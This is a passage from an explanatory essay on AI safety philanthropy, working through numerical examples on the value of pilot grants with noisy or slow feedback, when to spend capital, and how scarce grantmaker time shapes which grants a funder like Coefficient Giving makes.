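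A corrected score is still uncertain. In the first example, the corrected estimate of 5 has a standard deviation of about 0.87. If the funder has a sure alternative worth 5.5, it should not back the agenda outright, but a pilot that revealed the agenda's true value would be worth up to 0.15. A funder that is sceptical of high scores can therefore still pay to check some of them, as long as the checks are cheap.

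### Pilots with slow or misleading results

Coefficient Giving warns Tailwind's founders that they will have limited feedback. A company can track its revenue, but a safety organisation is trying to prevent a catastrophe, and its success is nearly impossible to measure. Pilots in this field will therefore often lead to the wrong conclusion, or to the right one late.

As before, agenda A has an even chance of being worth 10 or nothing. If the funder can fall back on something worth 6, an accurate pilot raises the average result from 6 to 8, so the pilot is worth up to 2. But a pilot might always recognise a success and sometimes mistake a failure for one, as when a safety method works on today's models but would fail on later ones.

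| Share of failures that look like successes | A's expected value after a good result | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 0 |

If the pilot costs 1, it is worth buying only when fewer than a third of failures look like successes. In the last row, even a good result leaves A worth less than the fallback, so the pilot can't change what the funder should do. A funder that believed the result anyway would average 5.6, less than the 6 it could get without a pilot.

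This gives funders a reason to spend part of a pilot's budget on making its result harder to fake, for example by testing a method on models that its developers have never seen. Reducing the share of misleading successes from 50 to 20 per cent would add 0.9 to the pilot's value, almost as much as the pilot costs. It is also a reason to be careful with early applications to Tailwind. Three months of progress may show that a team can hire and organise but reveal much less about whether its idea reduces risk.

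Delay reduces a pilot's value most when the funder does nothing else until the result arrives. Suppose A's pilot is accurate but takes two years, with a 10 per cent chance each year that the result will come too late. If the funder uses nothing in the meantime, the plan is worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.5, barely above the fallback. With a three-year pilot it is worth 5.8, and the funder would do better to skip the pilot. If the funder can use its fallback immediately and switch later at no cost, even the three-year pilot adds almost 1.5. Slow feedback is therefore a stronger reason to continue other work during a pilot than to skip the pilot.

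### When to spend is a separate question

The rules for choosing agendas don't determine how much a funder should spend this year. Suppose a funder could give away $100 million now or invest it for two years at a return of 7 per cent a year. It would then have $114.5 million, but with the same 10 per cent yearly risk, the chance that the money would still be in time is only 81 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth the same as spending $92.7 million now, so it makes sense only if the funder expects its later grants to do at least 8 per cent more good per dollar.

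Even so, spending everything at once may be wrong, because funders take the best opportunities first and each further dollar does less good. If the good done in each period grows with the square root of the money spent, the best plan is to spend $57 million now and the rest in two years.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, presents a more detailed model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, funders can invest their capital or spend it on research and influence, and they want to be well prepared whenever AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. Actual spending at the time was at most about 3 per cent a year.

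Spending has risen a lot since then. Coefficient Giving argues for spending quickly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. It also expects new donors to arrive and wants to build organisations that can use the new donors' money well. This second reason would apply even to a funder with long timelines.

Models of timing treat safety research as a single good, so funders can't use them to choose between interpretability and evaluations. When a grant produces information, though, the choice of what to fund affects when to spend the rest. Pilots are cheap compared with a large programme, so a funder that prefers to save most of its capital can still start them now. If the results make its later grants 8 per cent better, the pilots also justify the wait in the example above.

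### Money, people or evaluators' time

Philanthropic money for AI safety may soon grow much faster. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 2.5 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its safety work in 2026.

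Coefficient Giving says that staff time is already its main limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if one fewer is hired, that money usually sits unused for another year. The post is a job advertisement, so its author has a reason to stress the shortage, but the organisation's behaviour fits the claim. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

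A commenter who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund objected that five well-known organisations could each absorb another $10 million. The commenter argued that the shortage of grantmakers should be easy to fix if temporary evaluators can direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The author replied that some organisations want money from other donors so that they don't depend on one, that some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and that others are waiting for a review. The author also expected the new hires, at least on the author's own team, to spend most of their time developing strategy and finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which usually takes much longer than judging applications.

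Both sides are partly right, because the scarce resource differs between funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had already found uses for another $15 million in 2025, so money was still a limit there. At Coefficient Giving, the scarce resource is evaluators' time. For the organisations that receive the money, it is often people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck to progress, and successful hiring is half of the condition for Resolution's extra $52 million.

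A funder with too few evaluators will tend to favour large grants and renewals because they need less evaluation per dollar, even if small grants do more good per dollar. If a grantmaker works 2,000 hours a year and directs $30 million, that averages $15,000 an hour. A $200,000 pre-seed grant that takes 40 hours to investigate therefore uses time in which the grantmaker would normally direct $600,000.

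The funder should add the value of this time to the cost of each pilot. With pilots that cost 1, the reservation values of A, B and C were 8, 5 and 30. If evaluating each pilot uses time worth another 3, they fall to 2, 2 and 0, and C drops from first place to last. Reducing evaluation time would therefore raise the reservation values of risky agendas more than those of safe ones. Funders could do this by letting researchers who already know an area make small grants themselves, as Resolution plans to do with part of its base funding.
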